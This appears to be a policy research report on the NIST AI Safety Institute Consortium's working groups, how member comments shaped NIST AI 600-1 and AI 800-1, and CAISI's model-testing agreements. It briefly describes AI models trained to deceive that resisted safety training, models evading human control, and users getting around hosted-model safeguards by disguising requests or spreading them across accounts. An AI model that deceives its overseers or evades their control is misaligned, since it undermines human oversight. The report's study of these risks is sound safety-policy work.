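The consortium's members worked in five groups during 2024, on risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. NIST says the work began in January 2024, a few weeks before Raimondo announced the first members. NIST does not seem to have published minutes or reports from any of the groups. Most of what outsiders know about their results comes from a short announcement about the consortium's first in-person plenary, held that December.

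At the November 2023 workshop, NIST had said that it expected the groups to produce guidelines, tools, benchmarks and testing environments.

### Five groups and the executive order

The groups were to "sustain, scale, and implement" elements of Biden's order, according to *AI Innovation Lab*, a 2024 slide deck by Elham Tabassi, who was NIST's chief AI adviser. The slides are probably public only because she presented them to the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, a federal advisory committee that reviews NIST's work.

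Tabassi listed the groups without matching them to sections of the order. The table below matches them by name and subject.

| Working group | Closest task in the order | Harms most at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management for generative AI | Companion to the Risk Management Framework, section 4.1(a)(i)(A) | Mostly everyday harms and business compliance |
| Synthetic content | Report and guidance on authenticating and labelling content, section 4.5 | Fraud, impersonation, sexual abuse imagery |
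| Capability evaluations | Benchmarks for harmful capabilities, section 4.1(a)(i)(C) | Largely catastrophic, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks |
| Red-teaming | Guidelines for red-teaming, section 4.1(a)(ii) | Either kind, depending on what the testers look for |
| Safety and security | Guidelines on managing dual-use foundation models, section 4.1(a)(ii)(A), and perhaps the secure software companion, section 4.1(a)(i)(B) | Mostly deliberate misuse, along with ordinary software security |

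The tasks in section 4.1 were due by 26 July 2024, and the report on synthetic content was due a month earlier.

At the workshop, NIST had put red-teaming in the same working group as other tests before release and monitoring afterwards. It dropped the society and technology group before the launch. That group would have worked on standards and on putting the Risk Management Framework into practice. Some of that work may have moved to the risk management group, which dealt only with generative AI.

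NIST also had tasks under the order that don't fit the names of any of the five working groups. Tabassi's list of deadlines included guidelines on differential privacy (a mathematical way to limit what data reveal about any one person), a plan for international standards, and talks with companies that make DNA to order. Someone trying to build a virus might buy its genetic material from these companies. The groups may have discussed these subjects anyway.

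When the consortium launched, the law firm Mintz expected it to play an important part in carrying out the order, but noted in *Commerce Department Launches Cross-Sector Consortium on AI Safety* that NIST had not yet announced any concrete projects for it. By the end of April, less than three months later, NIST had released drafts of the generative AI profile, the secure software companion and the synthetic content report, and was still admitting members to the consortium.

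The working groups therefore had little time to influence those first drafts. The finished profile, NIST AI 600-1, credits consultations in the Generative AI Public Working Group, which was open to volunteers outside the consortium. Consortium members may have helped NIST revise the drafts, but anyone could send comments before the final versions came out. Tabassi's description of the groups suggests that NIST mainly wanted their help putting the guidance into use.

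### Who ran the groups and who took part

NIST does not seem to have said publicly who led each group. Tabassi's slides show two teams, one led by Reva Schwartz and the other by Yooyoung Lee, but do not connect either with a working group. Schwartz helped present the proposed groups at the November workshop, so she may have led one. According to NIST, members worked with staff from the AI Safety Institute and NIST's AI Innovation Lab.

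The size of the groups is also unknown. The consortium had more than 280 organizations by June 2024, so the groups would have averaged about 56 people if each organization had sent one person to one group. But some organizations joined several groups, and others may have joined none. Drafting a guideline with 56 people is hard, so smaller subgroups would have made sense. The only subgroup NIST is known to have named worked on chemical and biological security.

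Members' own pages mostly describe what they planned to do. The LF AI & Data Foundation had people in all five groups. White, Malaika and colleagues wrote for the foundation about contributing to "the discussion and planned deliverables" but didn't say what the deliverables were. They also called the second group "Synthetic Data", which usually means artificial data for training or testing models. NIST called it "Synthetic Content", meaning material such as AI-generated images and audio.

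MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, said when it joined the consortium that its existing AI safety group would drive its participation. It also said that few organizations were better suited to lead on standardized safety measurements. The Fast Mode reported that NVIDIA planned to contribute computing resources and its own open-source tools for red-teaming and security.

These announcements show that some members arrived with methods and tools they wanted others to use, but not whether the working groups adopted any of them. A member could also have done most of its work in its own projects and reported on it at the meetings.

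### The December plenary

Members met at the University of Maryland in December 2024 to review the year's work and plan the next year's. NIST gave the date as 7 December, but BABL AI, a member company that audits AI systems, gave it as 3 December in *BABL AI Senior Consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin Participates in NIST’s AI Safety Institute* (Werner, 2024). The earlier date is more likely because it was a Tuesday, while 7 December was a Saturday.

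Werner described the plenary as a hybrid event for members only, where they worked directly with NIST staff, shared lessons and discussed next steps. His article is one of the few public accounts of a consortium meeting by a member, but it is a company's publicity for its own consultant and reveals little about any disagreements.

NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, praised the members for "selflessly working with one another and with the government". NIST then named three results that members had presented:

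- findings on a voluntary template for reporting how organizations manage the risks of generative AI;
- ways to improve tests of whether AI models could help people misuse chemistry or biology;
- an assessment of safeguards against the misuse of models offered as a service.

NIST introduced these as examples, so members may have presented other work too. It did not name the presenters or their working groups, or direct readers to a report, slides or a copy of the template. The headline referred to research priorities for 2025, but the announcement listed none.

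### The reporting template

The template started from the generative AI profile, which NIST had finished in July. The profile suggests actions organizations can take against a dozen kinds of risk, including false answers, privacy breaches and information about weapons. It is voluntary, so organizations can choose which suggestions to follow and need not disclose their choices.

A template could give organizations a common way to report those choices. Suppose a bank wants to buy a customer-service chatbot, and one seller sends it a long safety report while another sends a list of test scores. If both filled in the same form, the bank could compare how they tested for false answers and what they did when they found a problem. The sellers would also save time if all their customers accepted the same form.

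The members presented "key findings" on how organizations could share this kind of information. They may have tried out a draft form or only discussed what it should contain. It is unclear whether they finished the form, and NIST doesn't seem to have published one. Companies would have been natural contributors because they would have to complete the form, but civil society groups could have pushed for questions about discrimination or privacy.

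The template was the closest of the three results to ordinary business compliance. It could still have been useful for catastrophic risks if it had included questions about how developers tested whether their models could help with weapons. But developers would have filled it in voluntarily, so a company with bad results could have left those answers out or not completed the form at all.

### Chemical and biological misuse

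The research on chemical and biological misuse probably came from the consortium's Chemical and Biological Security Task Group. NIST did not name the task group in December 2024, but in July 2026 it announced that it was "restarting" the group from the consortium's "previous incarnation". The task group most likely belonged to the working group on capability evaluations, though NIST has not confirmed this. The task group's leaders, members and start date are not public.

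The members reported on capability assessment, threat modelling and evaluation methodology, but NIST did not describe their findings.

Threat modelling means working out who might cause harm, what resources they have and where they would probably get stuck. An AI model that explains a basic laboratory technique might help an amateur a great deal but an experienced biologist not at all, because they would struggle with different things.

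In capability assessment, evaluators then test whether a model can help with the difficult steps. They might give it written questions to test its knowledge or ask it to solve problems in a laboratory procedure. A high score on questions that any textbook can answer would be weak evidence of danger.

Evaluation methodology concerns how to make such tests reliable. In an uplift study, for example, researchers compare people who use an AI model with people who have only ordinary sources, such as web search. They have to choose suitable participants, set a realistic task and decide how to score partial success. They also need enough participants to tell a real effect from chance, which makes these studies slow and expensive. Written tests are cheaper but may miss the practical skills that laboratory work requires.

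The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium member and the association of leading developers, publicly explained its thinking on these questions in response to a request for advice from the AI Safety Institute. The Frontier Model Forum (2024) recommended starting from clearly defined threat scenarios, finding the technical bottlenecks in each, and testing whether AI tools could remove or reduce them. It also urged NIST to invest in methods that account for the differences between general models and specialized scientific ones.

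The institute had published that request, NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), on 4 October. It covered models built for chemistry and biology, whereas the consortium's members reported on foundation models, which have much broader uses. The same methods could apply to both. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024) recommended a standardized set of tests for dangerous capabilities, which suggests that evaluators still lacked one that everyone accepted.

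The center dated its reply 3 December, probably the day of the plenary, so replies like this one are very unlikely to have shaped what members presented there. The replies show how two expert organizations approached the problem, but they are not the task group's conclusions.

The consortium's own result seems to have been a research agenda. NIST described it as "identifying paths to advance the science" and did not claim that members had tested a particular model or agreed on a standard. SecureBio, RAND, Gryphon Scientific and the companies that tested their own models for biological risks all had relevant expertise. This makes them plausible contributors, but no public list confirms that any of them took part.

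The government had a separate taskforce for more sensitive work, called TRAINS, which the institute chaired. Its members included the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories. NIST expected them to develop evaluation methods and conduct joint national security risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. Consortium members could discuss how to design biological tests without seeing the results of government tests.

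### Safeguards on models offered as a service

When a developer offers a model as a service, the model stays on servers the developer controls, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its answers, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. A user can try to get around these measures by disguising a request or spreading it over several accounts.

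Members presented assessments of the "challenges and next steps" in preventing such misuse, which could have ranged from discussions of known weaknesses to new experiments. NIST did not say whether members had tested real safeguards, what success rate they considered acceptable, or whether developers had agreed to change anything.

The contributors would have needed to know something about how attackers behave. Developers have the best records of attacks on their own services, while outside evaluators such as FAR AI have experience in breaking safeguards. A useful assessment would probably have drawn on both, but developers had reason to withhold details of successful attacks from competitors.

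The focus on hosted services left out models whose developers, such as Meta, had published the weights (the trained parameters). People who download the weights can run the model on their own computers and remove many of its safeguards. The developer can't monitor their requests or cut off their access.

NIST was working on much the same problem in public through NIST AI 800-1, its draft guideline on misuse. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the draft offered guidance for improving the "safety, security, and trustworthiness" of such models. The order uses the same words to describe the task that best fits the safety and security group. The assessment may have come from that group and may have informed later versions of the guideline, but NIST made neither connection in its announcement.

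Safeguards of this kind can prevent both catastrophic and everyday harm, since the same filter might block instructions for a nerve agent and a request to write a fraudulent email. The assessment mattered for catastrophic risk only insofar as members examined attacks with very serious consequences, and NIST did not say which attacks they examined.

### Which harms got attention

Two of the three results dealt with deliberate misuse, one of them specifically with chemical and biological misuse. This much attention to dangers that the small catastrophic-risk organizations cared about is only weak evidence of their influence, since the order had already singled out biosecurity and, according to Kelly's June slides, the institute's testing had an "initial focus" on capabilities that could threaten national security.

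None of the three results was about models escaping human control. The order had named that danger, and METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research all worked on it. The subject might have come up in the evaluation or red-teaming groups without producing anything NIST chose to mention. It may also have been harder to agree on, because people could more easily picture a terrorist asking a model for help than a model acting against its operators.

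The announcement also gave no result specifically about discrimination, jobs or synthetic content. In September 2024, academics and civil society leaders had asked the AI Safety Institute to clarify its mission and cover "a spectrum of risks and harms", according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024). Their request was about the institute rather than the consortium, but the three results would probably not have satisfied them. Only the reporting template had an obvious place for their concerns.

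### The public record

NIST published general goals for the consortium at the start and named the three results in December. FedScoop therefore slightly overstated the problem when it complained in May 2026 about the lack of public records of the consortium's meetings, goals and accomplishments. But readers could not check what the results were, and NIST gave even less information about the ordinary meetings.

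Todd Feathers, a journalist, requested the agendas and minutes of the consortium, "including its steering committee and working groups", under the Freedom of Information Act. MuckRock, a website that helps people file such requests, lists his request, *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*, as "Completed". That status usually means that an agency has released some records, but it does not show how complete they are. The request covered meetings held or scheduled by the time NIST processed it, so the records may not cover all of 2024. His mention of a steering committee does not prove that one existed.

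Keeping details of the December results confidential would protect biological test questions, let members speak candidly and avoid helping attackers. A detailed threat model could show an attacker which steps to concentrate on, and a report on weak safeguards could help people break them before developers had time to fix the weaknesses.

These reasons apply much less to the reporting template, which would be useful only if organizations outside the consortium could see it. NIST may have planned to publish it after finishing the work, but Trump revoked the order less than two months after the plenary, and the work may have stopped before anything was ready.

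The lack of published documents makes it impossible to tell how much the groups did. They could have met every week and produced long drafts, or held a few calls before a handful of people prepared the December presentations. It is also unclear whether catastrophic-risk organizations led the biological work, contributed a few comments or stayed away. Only drafts with named contributors could show whose ideas ended up in the results.

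## Whether catastrophic-risk groups shaped NIST's guidance

NIST named contributors to at least one document it finished in 2024, the final Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), published under the main title *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). It thanked eight staff members and guest researchers, the Generative AI Public Working Group and the wider community, and credited public comments. The same page mentions the consortium only as a body NIST had set up to continue the work of Biden's order.

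The credits therefore contain no evidence that consortium members shaped the profile. A better test is to compare what groups asked for with what NIST published. This is possible for two documents: the profile, which has a draft and a final version, and NIST AI 800-1, the guidance on preventing misuse of powerful models, which has two drafts.

### What one member asked for

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), one of the eight catastrophic-risk members, commented at length on the April 2024 draft of the profile, through the same public process as everyone else. In *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024) asked NIST to cover six more risks and 22 kinds of action. They wrote for themselves rather than for GovAI, but noted that it belonged to the consortium.

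The table shows five of their requests. The two right-hand columns draw mainly on the profile's list of risks and its governance tables, where most of these requests belong.

| Request | April draft | July final version | Closer to the request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List loss of control, and persuasion and deception, as risks | Misaligned goals and deceptive AI behaviour, under "Human-AI Configuration" | Neither | No, further away |
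| Set capability levels at which to pause | Minimum thresholds for approving deployment | Similar thresholds, and a plan to halt development or deployment if the risk is unacceptable | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Add generative AI to existing whistleblower policies | Protect people who report lawbreaking or a well-substantiated danger to public safety | Yes |
| Have outsiders check how developers manage risk | "independent audits or assessments" | "independent evaluations or assessments", in proportion to the risk | No |
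| Appoint a chief risk officer and a board risk committee | "accountable executives" to oversee AI, but no new posts | Neither | No, further away |

NIST moved furthest from GovAI's researchers on loss of control. Its April draft cited an experiment in which researchers taught a model to deceive and then failed to remove the behaviour with standard safety techniques. Murray and colleagues cited the same experiment when they asked NIST to list deception separately. By July, NIST had removed the passage and wrote that it covered only risks with an existing base of evidence, leaving out "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems".

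That rule doesn't obviously exclude deception, since NIST had just cited an experiment on deception. But the researchers had deliberately trained the model to deceive, so NIST could reasonably have seen the result as weak evidence that models would start deceiving people on their own.

None of the other risks they proposed became a separate category either. NIST covered one of them, collective failure, in a footnote explaining that if many employers or lenders rely on the same model, they can all make the same mistake at once. Murray and colleagues had also used hiring as their example. However, the April draft had already mentioned the problem briefly, so NIST may have been expanding its own text.

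The new line on halting is much weaker than what the groups asked for. They wanted developers to decide in advance which capabilities would make them pause, to commit to pausing if their safeguards were inadequate, and to have someone verify that they followed the policy. NIST suggested a plan to halt, but did not specify a trigger or anyone to check it. It also changed "actions" to "suggested actions" and dropped the "foundational" label, which in April had marked the minimum an organization should do.

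Even so, NIST added the halting line while drastically shortening the document. It cut the actions in the governance tables from 106 to 51, leaving out the last table, on failures in other companies' systems. But the table on risk tolerance grew from six actions to seven, and now included the halting plan and a plan to test highly capable models for help with weapons and cyberattacks.

NIST may not have needed GovAI's researchers for the idea. In its original Risk Management Framework of January 2023, it had already advised organizations to safely stop developing and deploying a system that posed an unacceptable risk, and it gave catastrophic risks as an example. In the profile, it wrote "large-scale risks" instead.

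The whistleblower request has a similar problem. Two days after NIST stopped taking comments on the draft, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for the freedom to warn the public about risks, and NIST's staff almost certainly knew about it.

NIST changed "audits" to "evaluations", contrary to the request. It made similar substitutions in at least two other places, including a line about clauses in supplier contracts. An audit usually checks a company's conduct against a standard, while an evaluation may only involve testing a model. Companies had reason to prefer the less demanding term, but NIST did not say who, if anyone, had asked for it.

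### How a non-member's requests fared

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) works on similar risks but is not on the February 2024 list of members. It answered NIST's public request for information shortly before the consortium launched. Its submission, *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024), made seven recommendations, at least two of which resemble lines in the final profile.

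IAPS asked NIST to recommend response plans for models with dangerous capabilities, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks and "model autonomy". NIST suggested "a test plan and response policy" for CBRN and cyber capabilities but did not mention autonomy. It also suggested writing the plan before building highly capable models, which fits IAPS's recommendation that developers start safety work earlier.

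Ee and colleagues also wanted guidance on threat modelling, which they called "an essential activity". NIST included a single line suggesting that organizations "engage in threat modeling", without explaining there how to do it. GovAI's researchers had asked for something very similar under the name "risk modelling". They had found that the April draft recommended modelling only for narrower subjects, such as toxic language.

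The AI Safety Institute was less receptive to IAPS's request for "adversary simulation," which means realistically imitating attackers who have money, patience and strong motives. In its second draft on misuse, published a year later, the institute listed this as a difficulty. It warned that organizations might be unable to imitate such attackers accurately, and that a realistic test could itself be dangerous or unethical.

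On these requests, IAPS did about as well as GovAI despite not being a member, so the profile shows little sign that membership gave GovAI an advantage. Both groups asked for independent outsiders to examine models or their developers. IAPS went into more detail, asking that outside evaluators get adequate access, independence, expertise and resources, but NIST's line on independent evaluations included none of these conditions.

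One piece of evidence suggests that GovAI, the consortium member, influenced the guidance. NIST had IAPS's comment for almost three months before it published the April draft, but that draft's governance tables don't include the lines on threat modelling and response plans. NIST added them after GovAI's researchers commented in May. Hearing similar advice from a consortium member may have helped, but NIST received other comments on the draft too.

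The comparison between the two groups is also imperfect because they drew on each other's work. GovAI's researchers cited a paper by IAPS staff on correcting models after release, and IAPS cited one from GovAI on outside scrutiny of AI developers. IAPS also recommended that NIST ask evaluators such as METR, another consortium member, what resources they needed. Members and non-members could therefore bring each other's ideas to NIST.

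### The guidance on misuse

NIST AI 800-1 should have suited the catastrophic-risk groups better, because the AI Safety Institute wrote it and it covers dangers such as biological weapons. NIST published the first draft with the final profile on 26 July 2024. Tech Policy Press called the release a "down-to-the-wire rollout" in *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*.

The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (January 2025), gives developers seven objectives: to identify how people might misuse a model, plan for that misuse, protect the model from unauthorized access, measure the risk, reduce it before release, monitor for misuse afterwards, and disclose what they did.

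Two organizations with a more commercial outlook had commented on the first draft: SIIA, a software industry association that belonged to the consortium, and the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. The table compares the second draft with their requests and with two that GovAI's researchers had made about the profile.

| Who asked | Request | Second draft of AI 800-1 |
|---|---|---|
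| SIIA | Label practices "aspirational" where technical guidance is lacking | Where the science falls short, practices may only help developers move towards an objective |
| SIIA | Allow for differences between models | Developers choose measures in proportion to their models' risks |
| Center for Data Innovation | Include a way to report misuse after release | Users and platforms can report misuse |
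| Center for Data Innovation | Cover misuse that spreads through networks of AI systems | No objective devoted to it |
| Murray and colleagues | Give more prominence to securing models and their weights | An objective on unauthorized access, to follow "if necessary" |
| Murray and colleagues | Cover accidents and loss of control | Deliberate misuse only |

SIIA got most of what it wanted, although the institute's passage on the limits of the science doesn't use the word "aspirational". The change makes the guidance easier to comply with, because a developer can miss an objective and still claim to be making progress. The change is also fair, because nobody knew how to measure some of these risks reliably. Many safety researchers would have given the institute the same advice.

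The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) had a more mixed result. The AI Safety Institute gave the public, model-hosting platforms and app stores a role in reporting misuse, which partly meets the Center's request.

The institute also limited the guidance to "marginal risk", meaning the danger a model adds to what people could do without it. A model adds little, for example, if a search engine gives the same answer. This matters a great deal to companies that release their models' weights, because critics often blame such models for information that is already public. The limit may well have been one of the recommendations that Meta and IBM's AI Alliance says NIST adopted. But safety researchers also measure marginal risk, for example in uplift studies.

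The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, also claimed success. Its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed "several changes aligned with our earlier feedback", including more detail on timing across a model's life. The center is not among the catastrophic-risk members on the February 2024 list. The AI Alliance, on the other side, recognized its own advice in the same draft, so the two groups' claims are poor evidence of who had more influence.

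The last row of the table matters most for METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, which worked on AI systems acting against people's wishes. The institute quoted the order's full definition of a dual-use foundation model, including the part about models evading human control, but then restricted the guidance to deliberate misuse and excluded accidents. NIST had already left speculative future risks out of the profile, so neither document clearly covered a model that escaped control without anyone misusing it.

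### Present status

NIST finished the profile. It still lists the document, credited to Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024), and updated the listing in April 2026.

NIST does not appear to have published a final version of AI 800-1 after the second draft, which was open for comment until 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* records consultations on both drafts. BABL AI, an auditing company, has published conflicting accounts of the document's status. In an update dated March 2026, its article *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) called AI 800-1 "still an active and current initiative" as of August 2025, but another page on the company's site describes it as finalized in mid-2025.

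### Why a match proves little

GovAI's researchers made 28 requests for risks and actions, counting only the main headings. With that many requests, some were bound to match the final profile even if nobody at NIST had read them.

Many of the ideas were also widely shared by 2024. Murray and colleagues themselves pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had policies for managing catastrophic risks, and that 13 more companies had recently promised to write them. NIST could have taken the idea of halting development from any of these companies or from its own framework. It also had many other advisers, and according to Werner, the second draft of AI 800-1 incorporated feedback from more than 70 experts.

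A missing match doesn't prove failure either, because a member could have talked NIST out of a bad idea before it reached a draft, or persuaded the institute's staff to run a test that no guideline mentions. Better evidence would be an email or marked-up draft in which NIST's staff adopted a member's wording and gave the reason.

The comparison is more informative where NIST moved away from a request. Murray and colleagues asked for more on deception and loss of control, but NIST removed the material it already had on those subjects. Their request clearly failed, though it may have slowed NIST's move away from them.

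### More say than their numbers suggest?

The safety groups were few, but they may have made up for it with expertise that few others had. The institute acknowledged in the second draft that developers might lack the expertise to assess chemical and biological risks, and that some of the necessary information was closely guarded.

If the consortium directly influenced either document, it was probably in the second draft's appendix on chemical and biological misuse. The appendix is 16 pages long, the same length as the section setting out the seven main objectives. FR Tracker's copy of the official notice lists it as new, along with an appendix on cyber misuse. Consortium members had presented their work on chemical and biological testing about six weeks earlier.

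But the institute had other sources for such an appendix. Its government partners included national laboratories, and President Biden had told it in an October 2024 memorandum to write guidance on testing these models. Outside experts could also send advice without joining the consortium. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) were public comments on the second draft.

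Personal connections may have helped too. In April 2024, Raimondo named Paul Christiano the institute's head of AI safety. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as an evaluation team. GovAI's six authors would probably have had contacts from their careers. Some had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind or advised the British government, and one was also a fellow at CNAS, another consortium member.

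Having a sympathetic official inside the institute was not enough to get loss of control into its main guideline, AI 800-1, which suggests that connections did not decide what NIST wrote. Christiano was known for his work on that problem, yet the institute left it out while he was there. He may have thought that guidance on misuse was more urgent or easier to write.

### Or less?

Small groups have few people to spare for meetings, but this probably mattered little for written comments. Six people at GovAI wrote detailed suggestions on the whole profile, with references and comments on specific lines. A large company could have assigned more staff, but their comments would not necessarily have been more useful.

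Developers' control of their models was a bigger obstacle. IAPS wanted NIST to recommend that developers give outside evaluators tools for deeper testing than ordinary customers could do. The second draft of AI 800-1 encouraged a community of independent evaluators and auditors, which METR and Apollo Research presumably welcomed. But it directed those evaluators mainly to documentation provided by developers, so they could miss problems that the developers had missed.

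Winning an argument over the guidance also mattered less because the guidance was voluntary. GovAI's researchers could count the halting plan as a success, but a developer could ignore it or write a plan with a threshold so high that no model would reach it. SIIA's members had less reason to fear demanding sentences, or to fight over each one, in a document they did not have to follow.

The comparison suggests that catastrophic-risk groups had some influence on individual lines in the guidance, mainly where the government and the companies already accepted the idea. They had much less influence on its scope, which mattered more. The case for greater influence is strongest on biological misuse, and the case for less is strongest on loss of control.

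### Did catastrophic risks crowd out present harms?

Civil rights groups had reason to worry about what NIST focused on. The closest thing to a documented complaint is the September 2024 request for the institute to cover a wider range of harms, and those who made it did not blame the safety groups.

The profile gives little support to the idea that catastrophic risks crowded out other concerns. Only one of its twelve risks is specifically about CBRN weapons. Most of the others concern problems people already had with AI, such as false answers, loss of privacy, discrimination and sexual abuse imagery. Between April and July, NIST expanded its definition of harmful bias to include historical and systemic bias. It also added harm to fundamental rights and unequal effects on different groups to the factors an organization should consider when ranking risks, and removed the passage on deceptive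 AI.

AI 800-1 gives the critics a better case. The institute counted sexual abuse imagery as misuse, but a biased hiring tool fell outside the guidance because it can discriminate without anyone misusing it. For such problems, the institute referred readers to the profile and to the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, still commented on the second draft (CDT 2025).

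Even so, NIST finished the document that covers discrimination, while the one devoted to weapons and cyberattacks was apparently still a draft.

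## Separate agreements with AI developers and evaluators

The AI Safety Institute got access to unreleased AI models through agreements with individual developers rather than through the consortium. It signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, more than six months after both companies joined the consortium.

The developers' membership in the consortium does not seem to have given the institute a way to test their models. In June 2024, Anthropic, a consortium member, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the UK's AI Safety Institute for testing before release, and the British testers shared their results with the US institute. According to MeriTalk, they did so under a partnership that the two institutes had signed in April.

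### Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2024

Each company signed a memorandum of understanding, which sets out what two parties intend to do together. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. In return, it planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to measure and reduce risks.

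*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding. A company could presumably hold back a model without breaking a contract, and NIST announced nothing that would let the institute stop a release. NIST also didn't say how long the testers would have with each model. A week might be enough to run automated questions, but not an uplift study with human participants.

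According to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024), California legislators were about to vote on a bill to regulate AI broadly. OpenAI and Anthropic may have wanted to show that voluntary testing could work, though this is only a guess.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026

The institute, by then renamed CAISI, announced agreements with three more developers on 5 May 2026. NIST said in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Trump administration's directives. MeriTalk identified the earlier partnerships as those with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST did not say which terms had changed.

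By then, the agreements had remained in place through a change of president and upheaval in CAISI's leadership. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the new director, Chris Fall, took over after Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, reportedly lost the post after four days.

NIST gave more detail about the testing than it had in 2024. It said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers "frequently" supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A model that refuses to discuss a nerve agent may lack useful information about it, or may have been trained to withhold it. Testers can find out which by removing the safeguards, and can then test separately how well the safeguards work.

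Staff from other agencies could take part in the evaluations, and the agreements allowed testing in classified environments. The government's TRAINS taskforce gave regular feedback. In March 2026, its members included the National Security Agency, and one of its goals was to pass findings to the government's national security community.

Developers also have a practical reason to let government testers in, because they cannot easily find out what the government knows about weapons programmes or foreign hackers. Microsoft wrote in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that testing for national security risks depends on expertise "uniquely held" by institutions like the Center and the agencies they work with. The company said it would develop shared frameworks, datasets and workflows for adversarial testing with NIST, and use what it learned in its own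 products.

In its announcement, NIST did not name the 40 or so models or say what the testers had found. It is also unclear whether a developer can block publication of a bad result, or whether any test has delayed a release.

xAI's agreement is good evidence that developers did not need the consortium to work with CAISI. The company is not on the February 2024 member list, and NIST did not reopen applications until 29 May 2026, more than three weeks after announcing the agreement. Unless xAI had applied by January 2024 and joined later, it could not have been a member.

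### The partnership table of March 2026

On 27 March 2026, NIST showed the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, its advisory committee, a table of CAISI's partnerships. In slightly shortened form, it reads:

| Type of agreement | What it gives CAISI | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Memoranda of understanding | Privileged access to models before and after release; confidential sharing of results; a waiver of the terms of service | "3 MOUs with Frontier labs", the UK institute, the General Services Administration |
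| CRADAs and DTAs | Private benchmarks; proprietary data on how AI is spreading; the ability to share benchmarks that CAISI has improved | METR, Scale AI, RAND, SecureBio, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Illinois, CSIS "and more", plus 290+ organizations through the consortium's CRADA |

"DTA" probably stands for data transfer agreement, though NIST did not spell it out on the slide. NIST also did not name the three frontier laboratories. It had announced only two such agreements by then, so the third may have been with one of the companies it named in May.

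The waiver lets CAISI's staff "jailbreak" models, or get around their safeguards. Companies often forbid customers to do this, so a consortium member might have needed the developer's permission to try it on a commercial model, even one that was already public.

In its table, NIST added the consortium's 290 members to the end of a list of direct partners instead of giving the consortium its own row, so it is impossible to tell which benefits, if any, came through the consortium. The seven organizations NIST named probably supplied something specific. The table covers only what CAISI gets, so information about what the partners get has to come from other sources.

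### The three routes compared

The table below combines NIST's slide with its announcements and with what is known about the consortium's contract.

| | Memorandum with a developer | Direct agreement with an evaluator | Consortium membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | CAISI gets access, often with safeguards reduced | No access listed | No right to other members' models |
| Benchmarks and data | Joint development, in Microsoft's case | CAISI gets private benchmarks and data, and can share improved benchmarks | Members could offer their own |
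| Confidentiality | CAISI and the developer share results privately | Terms vary, and few are public | The law protects members' trade secrets |
| Contact with government testers | Close, and may include other agencies | Joint work with CAISI, in the published examples | Meetings and working groups with NIST staff |

Scale AI announced in early 2024 that it was joining the consortium, and signed a direct agreement with the institute about a year later. FedScoop called the company the first outside evaluator authorized to assess models on the institute's behalf. Scale and the institute were to develop tests together, in subjects that might include mathematics, reasoning and coding. Developers could then have Scale test their models and choose whether to share the results with the institute. Unlike ordinary consortium members, Scale got official backing for a service it wanted to sell.

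OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for secure computing between organizations, signed a direct CRADA that NIST announced on the day of the committee's meeting. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) said that the agency and OpenMined would study how to run evaluations when the data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential. If the research succeeds, a biosecurity group might be able to test a company's model without showing the company its questions or receiving a copy of the model. That would solve a problem the consortium's contract left open.

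### What SecureBio and METR could do

SecureBio keeps several of its benchmarks private, including tests of molecular biology and human pathogens, according to *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026). Sharing the questions with a working group that included developers would have defeated the purpose of keeping them private. Under a direct agreement, SecureBio could give them to CAISI alone. CAISI could then use them to test an unreleased model it had received under a memorandum, without giving SecureBio access to the model. NIST has not publicly described this arrangement, though the March table is consistent with it.

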